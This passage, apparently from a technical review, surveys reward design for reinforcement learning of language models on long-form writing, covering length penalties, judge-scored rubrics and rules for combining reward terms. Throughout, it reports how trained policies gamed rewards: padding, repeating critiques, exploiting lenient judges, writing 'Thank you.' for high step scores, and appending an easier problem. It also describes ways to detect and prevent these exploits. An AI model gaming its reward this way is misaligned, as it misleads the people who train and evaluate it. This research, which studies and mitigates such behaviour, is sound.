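These reward terms also needed corrections. Short drafts scored too high because they had fewer sentences for the judge to mark down. A strong length penalty often made training unstable, so Rajendhran and colleagues multiplied the reward by a factor that grows with the square root of the length, with a minimum of 0.15. A draft a quarter as long as requested keeps half its reward. The trained model still wrote too little when asked for texts far longer than those it was trained to write, as in the last rows of the table. Rewarding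 literary qualities also produced overwrought prose, and adding a penalty for it had little visible effect. On a 20-point scale where higher is worse, GPT-5.4 rated the trained model 14.5 for purple prose and the original model 15.5. Human readers also complained of heavy, jargon-filled language.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues found that during training, their models drifted toward writing long narratives that were too short and greetings or slogans that were too long. They therefore penalize long-form texts only for falling below a minimum length and short-form texts only for exceeding a maximum, with each penalty capped at 5 points. Once a long-form text reaches the minimum, this term neither encourages nor discourages further padding.

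A format term subtracts another 5 points if the model plans before a short piece or fails to plan before a long one. The quality reward is +2 if a judge prefers the draft to another from the same group and −2 if it doesn't. A preferred draft in the wrong format therefore gets −3, less than the −2 for a rejected draft in the right one. The format rule always outweighs the judge's preference, which is reasonable only if planning improves every long text and worsens every short one. With these rewards, an 8-billion-parameter model's score on WritingBench rose from 77.1 to 82.4. Its accuracy in choosing when to plan rose from 74.5% to 91.4%, but a 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 64.7% to 56.8%.

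### Repetition without a length reward

Other kinds of reward can produce the same fault. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to write critiques. When the reward was the share of human critics' points that the model covered, it wrote far too many critiques. After the researchers switched to a measure that also counted precision, the model repeated identical critiques late in training. The reward for critiques rose while the reward for the final verdict fell. The researchers then added a check for repeated arguments to the scorer's instructions, the same kind of patch as in LongWriter-Zero.

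In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), training a small story model on rubric scores raised its repetition score from 11.5 to 13.6. The paper attributes such increases to judges that overlook repeated wording. Its own method, which uses pairwise comparisons and a curriculum, lowered the score to 7.5.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, attributes repetition to rewards for surface features combined with a weak drift penalty. It recommends a drift coefficient of at least 0.005, a repetition penalty and a limit on the reward for length. LongWriter-Zero is consistent with this explanation, since it had no drift penalty. But POLARIS-9B had none either and hardly repeated itself, so a missing drift penalty isn't enough to cause repetition.

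Format rewards can also make output shorter. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) rewarded a model for naming the better of two research ideas and for using the right format. Late in training, the model's reasoning grew very long and its reward collapsed. Its output then shrank to nine tokens, which was just enough to earn both rewards, and the reward recovered. The paper calls this reward hacking, though the model seems to have kept its accuracy and dropped only reasoning that the reward did not require. The same behavior would do more harm in essay writing, where reducing an essay to its required headings would remove its content.

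### Lengths that vary from run to run

A length reward scores each draft separately, but users also need a model to be consistent. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each model the same request five times. When asked for a story in 100 sections, GPT-4o mini wrote 959 words on average, with a standard deviation of 326. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's standard deviation was 3, but only because it stopped after two sections and about 176 words every time. The paper calls this "pseudo-stability". These are old models, but the distinction between stability and pseudo-stability matters for any length reward. If every draft in a GRPO group is equally short, the policy learns nothing from the length term.

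Their remedy needs no reward. As the model writes, a program adjusts next-token probabilities to suppress tokens associated with known failures, such as ending too early. This raised the average length of the base model's output by 148% and cut the variation in length by 69%, and He and colleagues report that quality stayed high. The model can't learn to exploit the method during training, because the method doesn't change the model's weights. It can still produce padding, because the model has to keep writing when it is prevented from stopping.

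## Checklists scored by a judge model

A program can count words and find copied lines, but it can't tell whether a report answers its question or supports its conclusions. To score qualities like these, designers give a judge model a checklist, or rubric, and use its score as the reward. The judge may credit items that the text doesn't meet, and the checklist may omit something that matters to readers. Experiments on medical and scientific questions found both problems. A more accurate judge credited far fewer unmet items, but judges working without the checklist still rated the model's answers lower after training than before.

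### Turning a checklist into a reward

In its basic form, as Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe it, the reward is a weighted sum of the scores for the separate items. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a version that also handles faults and always lies between 0 and 1:

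$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $g_k$ is 1 if the judge decides that item $k$ describes the text and 0 if not. Good qualities have positive weights and faults have negative ones, so avoiding a fault raises the score by the size of its weight. The table shows an invented rubric for a report on closing a city center to cars.

| Item | Weight | Draft A | Draft B | Blank page |
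|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a clear recommendation | 4 | yes | yes | no |
| Estimates the effect on shop sales | 3 | yes | yes | no |
| Discusses disabled drivers | 2 | no | yes | no |
| Cites a source that does not exist | −3 | no | yes | no |
| Reward | | 10/12 = 0.83 | 9/12 = 0.75 | 3/12 = 0.25 |

The rubric ranks all three, whereas a single pass-or-fail grade would fail them all and give GRPO no difference in reward to learn from. However, the rubric gives credit for separate qualities, while the paragraph scores for adherence, coherence and relevance give credit for separate passages.

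The weights also determine which faults a text can make up for. If the item on disabled drivers had a weight of 4, draft B would outscore draft A, 11/14 to 10/14, despite its invented source.

Shan and Shao compare formats for checklist items. Yes-or-no items are easy to add up but coarse, while written critiques are more expressive but hard to turn into a number. Items with several described levels are a compromise.

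### When the judge credits too much

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and scientific questions, using GRPO and a separate rubric for each question. They ran the training twice in each field, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), and changed nothing else. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then scored the same answers against the same rubrics, but the reward never included the panel's scores.

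The researchers checked the policy every 25 training steps. An item is newly credited if the training judge accepts it at one check but did not at the check before. The exploitation rate is the share of newly credited items, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{k \in A_t \cap B_t} w_k}{\sum_{k \in A_t} w_k}$$

$A_t$ contains the items, across all questions, that the training judge newly credits at check $t$, and $B_t$ contains the ones among them that the whole panel rejects. If the training judge newly credits items with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects only the item with weight 3, the rate is 3/10, or 30%.

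| Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training: medicine, science | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83%, 76% | rises from 39% to 65% | rises from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92%, 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge in medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36, while the training reward kept climbing. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern. Their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

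The panel's results are supported by an outside test, HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The score of the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. The paper reports that this fall cancelled 25% of the gain, but its scores give 19%. The policy trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316.

The rise in the exploitation rate is better evidence of reward hacking than its level. A judge that made random mistakes would wrongly credit some new items at every check, even if the policy had learned nothing. Once real improvement stops, these mistakes make up a growing share of new credits, so they may explain part of the rise too. Random mistakes are less likely to explain the fall on HealthBench.

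It is also unclear how many of the strong judge's credits were wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with human experts on a separate set of answers. On a scale where 100 means full agreement, GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80 and the panel members between 79 and 81, so some of the rejected credits may be disagreements between equally good judges. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. This gap of four to six points on ordinary answers can evidently matter a great deal once a policy trains against the judge.

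### Three kinds of mistake

Across the four runs, the panel unanimously rejected 53,447 credits. GPT-5.4 explained each one in a sentence, and Mahmoud and colleagues grouped the explanations into three types.

| The judge's mistake | Share | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Credits a compound item that the text only partly meets | 36.0% | The item asks for costs and benefits, and the text gives only costs. |
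| Treats something implied or missing as if the text stated it | 34.6% | The item asks for a statement that a survey was small, and the text only advises caution. |
| Accepts a loose match | 29.4% | The item asks about shop sales, and the text discusses the local economy in general. |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The weak judge's instructions already required it to reject an item unless the text met every part, so stricter wording alone may not help. Splitting compound items should remove some mistakes of the first type. The analysis assumes the panel was right, since its prompt asked GPT-5.4 to explain why the training judge "was fooled".

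### A warning from the model's own probabilities

Running three large models at every check is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a signal that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, have it write ten answers to each question, and measure how probable those answers are under the same policy with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \frac{1}{|y|}\Big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, C)\Big]$$

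Here $C$ is the rubric and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in answer $y$. The gap is normally negative and moves toward zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric the way it would write with it.

Within each run, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, while the training reward didn't indicate when to stop. The benefit of stopping at the gap's best value was modest. Across the three policy sizes, training until the judge's reward peaked left the panel's score 0.45 to 1.81 points out of 100 below its peak, compared with at most 0.13 points when stopping at the gap's best value.

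In the same measurements, the original model scored 0.75 on the medical questions with the rubric in its prompt and 0.25 without it. Training with the weak judge never raised the no-rubric score above 0.38. The model could therefore meet most items when it knew what they were, and training mainly had to teach it to anticipate them. The gap between the scores with and without the rubric covers only the rubric's items, so it can't be used to detect problems with a quality that the rubric leaves out.

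### An accurate judge with an incomplete list

To test the rubric itself, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong judge to the original on 500 questions. The panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% without it. These figures come from the paper's text; its table of majority votes, which excludes ties, gives 86.3% and 82.2%. On 70% of the questions in that table, the panel preferred the trained model's answer with the rubric and the original's without it.

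The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward including things, not avoiding errors. A language model sorted their 12,956 items by type. Items that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight. Items about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of items the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

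Items that check correctness had only 3.6% of the weight. A typical one requires an answer to contain no incorrect medical statement, so errors after the first don't lower the score further. Answers that met more of the "present" items tended to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. The policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly by making more claims.

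However, the judges without the rubric were not neutral. They were instructed to rate conciseness as one of five qualities and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Mahmoud and colleagues did not ask human readers to compare the two models, and the trained model scored higher on the physicians' rubrics in HealthBench, so the size of the decline is less certain than its direction.

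On HealthBench questions, the same judges rated the trained model 0.24 points lower overall, compared with 1.02 points lower on the original questions. The paper links the smaller effect to HealthBench's rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to things to avoid. But these judges never saw those rubrics, and the model wasn't trained on them. The questions themselves, or the model's shorter answers to them, are a better explanation.

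By GPT-5.4's ratings, a stronger training judge reduced the overall decline from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

### An abstract in one sentence

An incomplete checklist can also make a text too short. In *ACTG-ARL*, Hu, McKenna and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write synthetic abstracts of biology papers, for use where the real texts are private. Each request specified eight attributes, such as the research area, the organism and the kind of data. A second model read the abstract and filled in the same eight attributes, and the reward was the share that matched the request.

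The policy learned to write one-sentence summaries. One 16-word summary, about memory and synapses in fruit-fly larvae, scored eight out of eight, although the real abstracts averaged about 300 tokens. No attribute required a full abstract. The scorer also credited the study with relying on animal or cell replicates, which the sentence didn't mention.

As the match with the requested attributes improved, the resemblance to real abstracts collapsed. Hu and colleagues repaired this by adding an imitation term to the loss:

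$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{RL}} + \gamma\, \mathcal L_{\text{imitation}}$$

The examples to imitate came from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. For each request, it wrote several abstracts, and the program kept the one that matched the most attributes. The weight $\gamma$ started high and decreased during training. The new model matched nearly as many attributes as the one trained on the reward alone, and its abstracts again resembled real ones. Training on reference summaries had fixed the ROUGE-trained summarizer in much the same way. The method requires a starting model that already writes in the right form.

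### A rubric for fiction

The rubric behind POLARIS-9B, the story model that hardly repeated itself, puts most of its points on faults. Rajendhran and colleagues compute the score as

$$s = P - N + B - D$$

$P$ is worth up to 100 points for six strengths: following the prompt, plot and pacing, characters, voice, scenes, and themes. $N$ subtracts up to 151 points for ten faults, including inconsistency, stock phrases, too much summary, predictability, and overwrought language. $B$ and $D$ are a bonus and a penalty of up to 8 points each for anything the checklist misses.

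Faults therefore account for about 60% of the available points, far more than in the medical rubrics. This weakens the incentive to keep adding content, but it is also why short drafts scored too high until Rajendhran and colleagues scaled the reward by length.

Each GRPO group also includes a human-written story beside five drafts from the policy. The program scores the human story with the same reward and compares it with the drafts' average, so the policy usually learns to make the human text more likely. This is meant to keep the policy learning when the drafts' scores become too similar to provide much training signal. The table shows rubric scores from GPT-5.4, which was not the training judge.

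| Stories written by | All lengths | 8,000–12,000 words requested |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 18.5 | −11.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, imitation of human stories only | −60.6 | −71.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, rubric reward | 49.7 | 37.7 |
| POLARIS-9B (rubric reward and human stories) | 52.1 | 44.1 |
| Human authors | 68.7 | 71.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.4 | 59.5 |

Most of the gain came from the rubric reward, and the human stories helped mainly with stories longer than those in training. GPT-5.4 scored its own stories above the human-written ones on average, so the rubric score may partly reflect GPT-5.4's preferences. The two human readers who preferred POLARIS-9B to the untrained model had no clear preference between it and a model three times its size. They also complained repeatedly of contradictory details and confusing transitions, although the rubric penalizes inconsistency. The approach needs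 a capable judge at every step, and the full version also needs a suitable human story for every prompt.

### Hiding items during training

A fixed checklist gives the policy the same targets at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead removes a random share of the items each time it computes rewards, always keeping at least three. The judge scores all drafts for one prompt against the same shortened list, so their scores remain comparable.

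Hiding items at random makes a lead that depends on one item less reliable. Suppose one draft beats another by 4 points and the program hides each item half the time. If the whole lead comes from one 4-point item, the remaining lead will be either 4 or 0. If it comes from four 1-point items, the remaining lead will usually be between 1 and 3. The average is 2 in both cases, but the lead from a single item varies twice as much. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

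GPT-4o-mini judged the Qwen3 models during training, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked them every 20 steps on other question sets. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model. "Late" means the average over steps 400 to 600, and wrongly credited items are those that only the training judge accepted.

| Field and list | Best score from the stronger judge | Late score | Wrongly credited items, late |
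|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full list | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4% |
| Medicine, about half hidden | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2% |
| Science, full list | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| Science, about half hidden | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5% |

Late in training, every answer in the science run with the full checklist reached the length limit, and late answers in general were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. Hiding checklist items slowed this decline but did not stop it. Stopping the ordinary science run at its best point would have given a score of 67.5, ten points higher than the late score with hidden items. But finding that point requires a stronger judge, which in this case cost twenty times as much per token. Measuring the self-internalization gap might be a cheaper way to find it, though the experiments didn't test that.

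Hiding 20% to 50% of the items worked in medicine, but hiding 60% gave a late score slightly below the full list's. Near-duplicate items also weaken the method, because if three items cover the same thing and the program hides each half the time, all three are hidden together only 12.5% of the time. Hiding similar items as a group improved the results further at every model size. The list must still cover what matters, because the method can't reward a quality that no item describes. Each result comes from a single training run.

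### Attacking the list beforehand

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find gaps in a rubric before training starts. A language model drafts the rubric, and an attacker model tries to write a bad response that meets every item. For example, if a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only the city's name, an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. If a separate quality judge confirms the defect, a repair model revises the rubric. The program accepts the revision only if the bad response now fails an item and a reviewer finds the other valid items intact. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

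The researchers tested how often the rubrics gave the better of two responses the higher score. RubricArmor's rubrics did so 77.09% of the time on average across nine test sets, compared with 73.97% for the best competing method and 70.11% for the first-draft rubrics. Accuracy was 71.69% when the attacker only described possible defects without writing a response. The rubrics hardly grew in length, so the gain came from better items rather than more items.

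Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three small models with the rubrics from five methods. RubricArmor did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, often by a small margin. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 24.34% on length-corrected AlpacaEval with RubricArmor and 22.84% with the runner-up. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 42.43% and 42.15%, respectively. The researchers did not track wrongly credited items during training, so the evidence on reward hacking is indirect. They point out that the gains hold after correction for length and formatting.

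The method relies on the quality judge, whose mistakes end up in the rubric, and on an attacker that finds the same tricks as the policy. It also counts an attack as successful only if the response gets full marks. A policy that receives partial credit can use a trick to raise its reward while failing other items, and the search doesn't cover such cases.

### Replacing items that every draft meets

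Some items stop being useful once the policy has learned them, because when all the drafts in a group get full marks on an item, it adds the same amount to each score and has no effect on the advantages. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces up to three such items at a time. A language model compares the current drafts and writes new items about differences that the remaining items don't cover. The judge then rescores the same drafts.

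Their main test used video scripts. In one case, all eight drafts got full marks for including the elements in the request. The new checklist item was whether the ending explained the earlier clues. One script scored zero on it because its ghost turned out to be a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Average script score out of 100 |
|---|---|
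| None | 63.66 |
| Fixed list for each request | 71.98 |
| New items reward strengths | 73.96 |
| New items penalize flaws | 75.80 |

These are averages over four training runs. Items about flaws did best, which fits the finding that ordinary rubrics include too little about what to avoid. They made the drafts' scores differ again in 78.2% of revisions, though every draft later got full marks on 24.5% of the tracked new items too. Two other methods of changing the list during training did slightly worse than the fixed list, so changing the list is not enough by itself.

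GPT-5.4 both wrote the new items and scored the final scripts, which could favor the method, so human readers provide a better check. In 60 comparisons, a majority of readers preferred the script from the model trained with flaw items 38 times and the script from the model trained with a fixed list 13 times. On WritingBench, the gain over a fixed list was only 0.08 points on a ten-point scale.

Replacing an item also risks dropping a requirement that the policy never learned, if the judge mistakenly credits every draft with meeting it. Even when the judge is right, keeping the old item has some value because it would penalize a later draft that failed it. Tian and colleagues report that the scripts still largely met the earlier requirements later in training, but their runs lasted only two passes through the data.

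## How reward terms are combined and when fewer work better

A designer with several rewards needs a rule for combining them into the single number used to train on each draft or passage. The rule can add the rewards, average them, keep only the lowest, or give one only if the draft meets some other condition. This choice matters as much as the rewards themselves. In several recent experiments, the scores for separate steps were sensible, but the way they were combined led the model to write needless steps, one enormous step, or no solution. Extra rewards helped most when the model would almost never have received the final reward without them. Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics and other tasks with short or checkable outputs, so it only suggests what may happen with long prose.

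### What a weight means

In a weighted sum, the weights set an exchange rate between qualities. Suppose a judge scores a report from 0 to 1, and the designer adds 0.05 for each citation. Four more citations add 0.2, so if including them lowers the judge's score by 0.1, the total still rises by 0.1. Training therefore favors adding the citations, even though the designer may not have intended that tradeoff.

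In GRPO, a reward term's influence also depends on how much it varies within a group of drafts. If the standard deviation is 0.02 for the judge's scores and 0.3 for a length reward, length will largely determine which drafts training reinforces, even if the two terms have equal weights. Normalizing each reward separately, as LongWriter-Zero did, avoids this.

However, normalizing each reward term separately makes the penalty for a formatting mistake grow as such mistakes become rarer. If four of eight drafts fail a format check, each of the four gets a format advantage of −1. If only one fails, it gets about −2.6 and the other seven get about +0.4. An otherwise excellent draft with one small formatting mistake can therefore end up with the lowest total advantage in its group.

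### Why a sum rewards extra steps

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) examined the effects of adding up scores for the steps of a mathematical solution. A step's return is usually the sum of its own score and all later ones. The researchers trained a process reward model on human judgments of individual steps, then used it to train three small models.

In one example, the model wrote three steps of general thinking about the problem, then six steps attempting a solution. The thinking steps scored well, and several of the solving steps contained errors. When the rewards were summed, the three thinking steps had returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six solving steps had negative returns, including two that had scored well. The update therefore made thinking more likely and solving less likely. With further training, the model learned to write only the thinking.

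Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with a return based on the worst step. If $r_i$ is the score of step $i$ and $w$ is the step with the lowest score out of $n$, the return for step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst score. Later steps get nothing, because they can't have caused that score. The table applies both rules to an invented three-step solution.

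| Step | Score | Return with a sum | Return with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks about the problem | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| Makes an error | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Continues from the error | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

If the model adds another thinking step that scores 0.9, the first step's return rises from 0.7 to 1.6 under the sum but stays at −0.6 under the minimum.

The change needs very little new code. The program multiplies each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores,

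$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\, r_i$$

and then adds up the results as before. Cheng and colleagues set $T$ to 0.1, which in the example would give the error more than 99.9% of the weight.

When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the sum of the step scores, performance collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, average accuracy on five tests was about 30%, well below the untrained model's 39.5%. Training on the minimum of the same scores matched the accuracy of training on correct final answers in about 30% as many training steps, as measured on one of the tests. This count leaves out the work of scoring each step of the model's answers. The table shows average accuracy on all five tests, and its last two rows use the minimum.

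| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 38.6% | 39.5% | 33.5% |
| Correct final answer | 43.8% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
| Step scores | 45.6% | 49.3% | 40.3% |
| Step scores, plus final answers for 10% of problems | 47.6% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

Step scores alone did about as well as known answers alone, and combining the two did best on every model. The largest gain was on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where adding known answers raised the average by 4 points, but nearly all of that came from one test, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%. The average on the other four tests rose by about half a point. The gains of 2 and 3 points on the other two models were spread more evenly across the tests.

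Using known answers also prevented a failure that taking the minimum only delayed. In every run that used step scores alone, the model eventually learned to write "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. On the Qwen2.5-Math series, this happened at about training step 270, when the rewarded scores rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The process reward model reads from left to right, so its score for a step cannot depend on whether anything follows. "Thank you." contains no mathematical error, so it gets a high score even when it is the entire solution.

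Known answers are not a complete safeguard either. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the step scores but kept the final-answer reward unchanged. Training went well until step 361, when long, highly repetitive solutions that happened to end in the right answer began to appear. By step 365, accuracy had collapsed. Counting such solutions as wrong helped little because the model produced forms of repetition that the detector missed, much as LongWriter-Zero's paraphrases got past its overlap check.

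Scoring a long report by its lowest paragraph score would remove the incentive to add paragraphs, but it would create an incentive to write fewer, since each new paragraph could set a new low. If paragraph scores are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected lowest score among $n$ paragraphs is $1/(n+1)$, or about 0.17 for five paragraphs and 0.09 for ten. A fixed outline would remove this incentive, because the model could no longer choose the number of sections. Using the minimum also gives no reward for improving a paragraph that is already good. It suits mathematics better, where one wrong step can invalidate everything after it.

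### Averages that reward more steps or fewer

An average seems safer than a sum, since an extra step of ordinary quality doesn't raise it. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, found that a model could exploit it anyway. They trained a judge model to check a mathematical solution step by step and then give a verdict $y$ on the whole, either 1 or 0. One of their rewards combined the verdict with the share of steps that the judge marked correct, $k$ out of $n$:

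$$R = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

The model can raise the share of sound steps by splitting them. If one step in four is wrong, the share is 0.75. Splitting each of the three sound steps in two raises it to six out of seven, or 0.86, but the error remains. In a published example, the model's solution to one problem grew from 19 steps at training step 80 to 39 at step 270, as the model broke simple additions into several calculations. This reward led to the lowest accuracy of the four that Rahman and colleagues compared.

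Other rules had the opposite effect. One of the four, taken from earlier work, divided each step's reward by the number of steps, and the model learned to put its entire solution into a single step. Cheng and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they tried a different baseline. In both cases, the program subtracted an average per-step reward at every step. If two solutions each have a total reward of 0.8 and the average is 0.1, a solution with two steps keeps 0.6 after the subtraction, while one with eight steps keeps 0. As long as the average is positive, dividing the same work into fewer steps leaves a higher total reward. Cheng and colleagues avoided this by dividing by the maximum solution length, which is the same for every solution.

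The same flaw could easily appear in training on reports. Suppose a program gives each paragraph a reward and subtracts the typical paragraph's reward. Average paragraphs then add nothing to a report's total, as the designer intends. But if the typical reward comes from a different set of reports and is slightly too high, every paragraph break slightly lowers the total, and the model can learn to write enormous paragraphs. If it is slightly too low, the model can learn to write tiny ones.

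Rahman and colleagues used a much simpler reward, the judge's final verdict alone, and raised average accuracy on three tests to 41.1%, compared with 38% for training on known answers. But the verdict worked this well only when the judge explained its check of each step. Accuracy was 34.0% with a judge that marked the steps without explaining and 33.5% with one that gave only a verdict. A judge that examines each part of a text closely can therefore provide a better reward, even when the policy receives only one number at the end.

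The best of the four rewards, at 44.0%, used the step judgments only to decide which steps to update based on the verdict. The update covered only the steps marked correct when a solution's advantage was positive, and only those marked incorrect when it was negative. The judgments couldn't add to the total reward, so splitting a step earned nothing directly. Even so, without a penalty on the number of steps, solutions kept getting longer because the judge missed more errors in long ones, which created an incentive that isn't visible in the reward formula.

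### Gates and caps

A gate gives one reward only if the output meets a separate condition. Unlike a weight, it does not let a high score on one quality make up for failure on another. Rahman and colleagues needed a gate even for their simplest reward. Without it, the model attempted the problem it had been given, then added a different problem it could solve. The judge approved the second solution, the reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps for two of the three judges, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Their gate gave the reward only if the output had exactly one answer and nothing after it.

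The critic in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* had a gate on its verdict. The model compared two responses, wrote a critique and named the better one. Its reward was

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda\, R_{\text{critique}} & \text{if the verdict is right} \end{cases}$$

where $R_{\text{critique}}$ is 1 if the critique makes much the same main points as a human critic's and 0 otherwise. The gate cost little, because a wrong verdict almost always came with a flawed critique. The reverse was not true. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the better response, its critique was still flawed 26% of the time, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet the figure was 34%. With only two possible verdicts, a model can often be right by luck, so a reward for the verdict alone is noisy. Adding the critique reward improved the verdicts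 of two small models on held-out examples after about 70 training steps.

The critic described earlier went on to repeat identical critiques while its reward for the verdict fell, and a gate like this one does not rule that out. With $\lambda = 1$, a critic that gives the right verdict 80% of the time, and a good critique in half of those cases, gets an average reward of 1.2. A critic that gives the right verdict only 70% of the time, but whose critique gets credit in 90% of those cases, averages 1.33. The gate blocks credit for critiques that come with a wrong verdict, but the model can still raise its average reward by improving one term at the expense of the other.

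A cap limits how much one term can contribute. *ACE-SQL* (Chen, Jian and colleagues, 2026) combined a cap with a gate to control length in a system that writes database queries. A correct query earned 1 point, minus a penalty that started at 512 tokens and reached its maximum of 0.5 at 2,048 tokens. A wrong query earned 0 at any length. Even the longest correct query therefore scored higher than any wrong one, and shortening a wrong query gained nothing. The cosine reward described earlier, by contrast, gave higher rewards to longer wrong answers, and the model padded them. During reinforcement learning in *ACE-SQL*, average output length fell from 1,900 tokens to 930 while accuracy rose from 63.6% to 65.3%.

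Gates are easier to justify for queries than for essays. A program can run a query and check whether the result is right, but an essay would need a pass mark on a judge's scale. With a pass mark of 0.7, a draft that scores 0.71 could get its full reward while one that scores 0.69 gets nothing, although the judge might reverse the two scores on a second reading. A gate that few drafts pass also makes the reward sparse again. For long text, gates seem best suited to conditions that a program can check reliably, such as whether the draft is finished and its links work.

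### Fading a term out

A reward that helps at the start of training can do harm later. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers by calling software tools over many turns. One model judged the finished work, while another scored each turn. The advantage for turn $t$ of attempt $i$ was

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda\, A_{i,t}^{\text{process}}$$

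with each part normalized separately. In one run $\lambda$ stayed at 0.5 for all 50 updates. In another it stayed at 0.5 until update 20, fell to zero by update 30 and remained there. A third run used only the outcome. The table gives the scores on 81 tasks from films that were not in the training data. "Fine cut" tasks, which involve adding sound and transitions, took the most turns.

| Training | Score, all tasks | Score, fine cut | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts stopped by a limit |
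|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52 | 0.3% |
| Turn scores, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 166 | 44.1% |
| Turn scores, faded out | 0.447 | 0.293 | 100 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the outcome reward began to fall after update 30 while the turn scores kept rising. The model looked at more footage and reasoned at greater length, which the single-turn judge scored highly, but it often ran out of turns before delivering anything. The formula helps explain this because a turn's process reward affects only that turn's advantage. One more careful inspection therefore gets full credit, and the harm from running out of turns appears only in the outcome term.

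Fading out the turn scores kept most of the model's careful habits and restored its ability to finish. Nearly all of the advantage over outcome-only training came from the fine cut tasks. On the other three kinds of task, fading averaged 0.568 and outcome-only training averaged 0.559. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a single outcome reward is least informative on long tasks because a long attempt mixes good turns with bad ones. A judge marked 17% of turns as good and 36% as bad in the untrained model's fine cut attempts, and found far fewer bad turns in the other tasks.

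Zhao and colleagues chose the schedule after seeing where the run with a fixed weight went wrong, and they repeated the evaluations but not the training. Another task would probably need different timing, and the only method they offer for finding it is to watch the outcome reward. This is also possible in long writing if a trusted judge scores finished reports separately from the added terms. *AgentCPM-Report* used a similar sequence for research reports, training on separate skills first and on the finished report's quality last.

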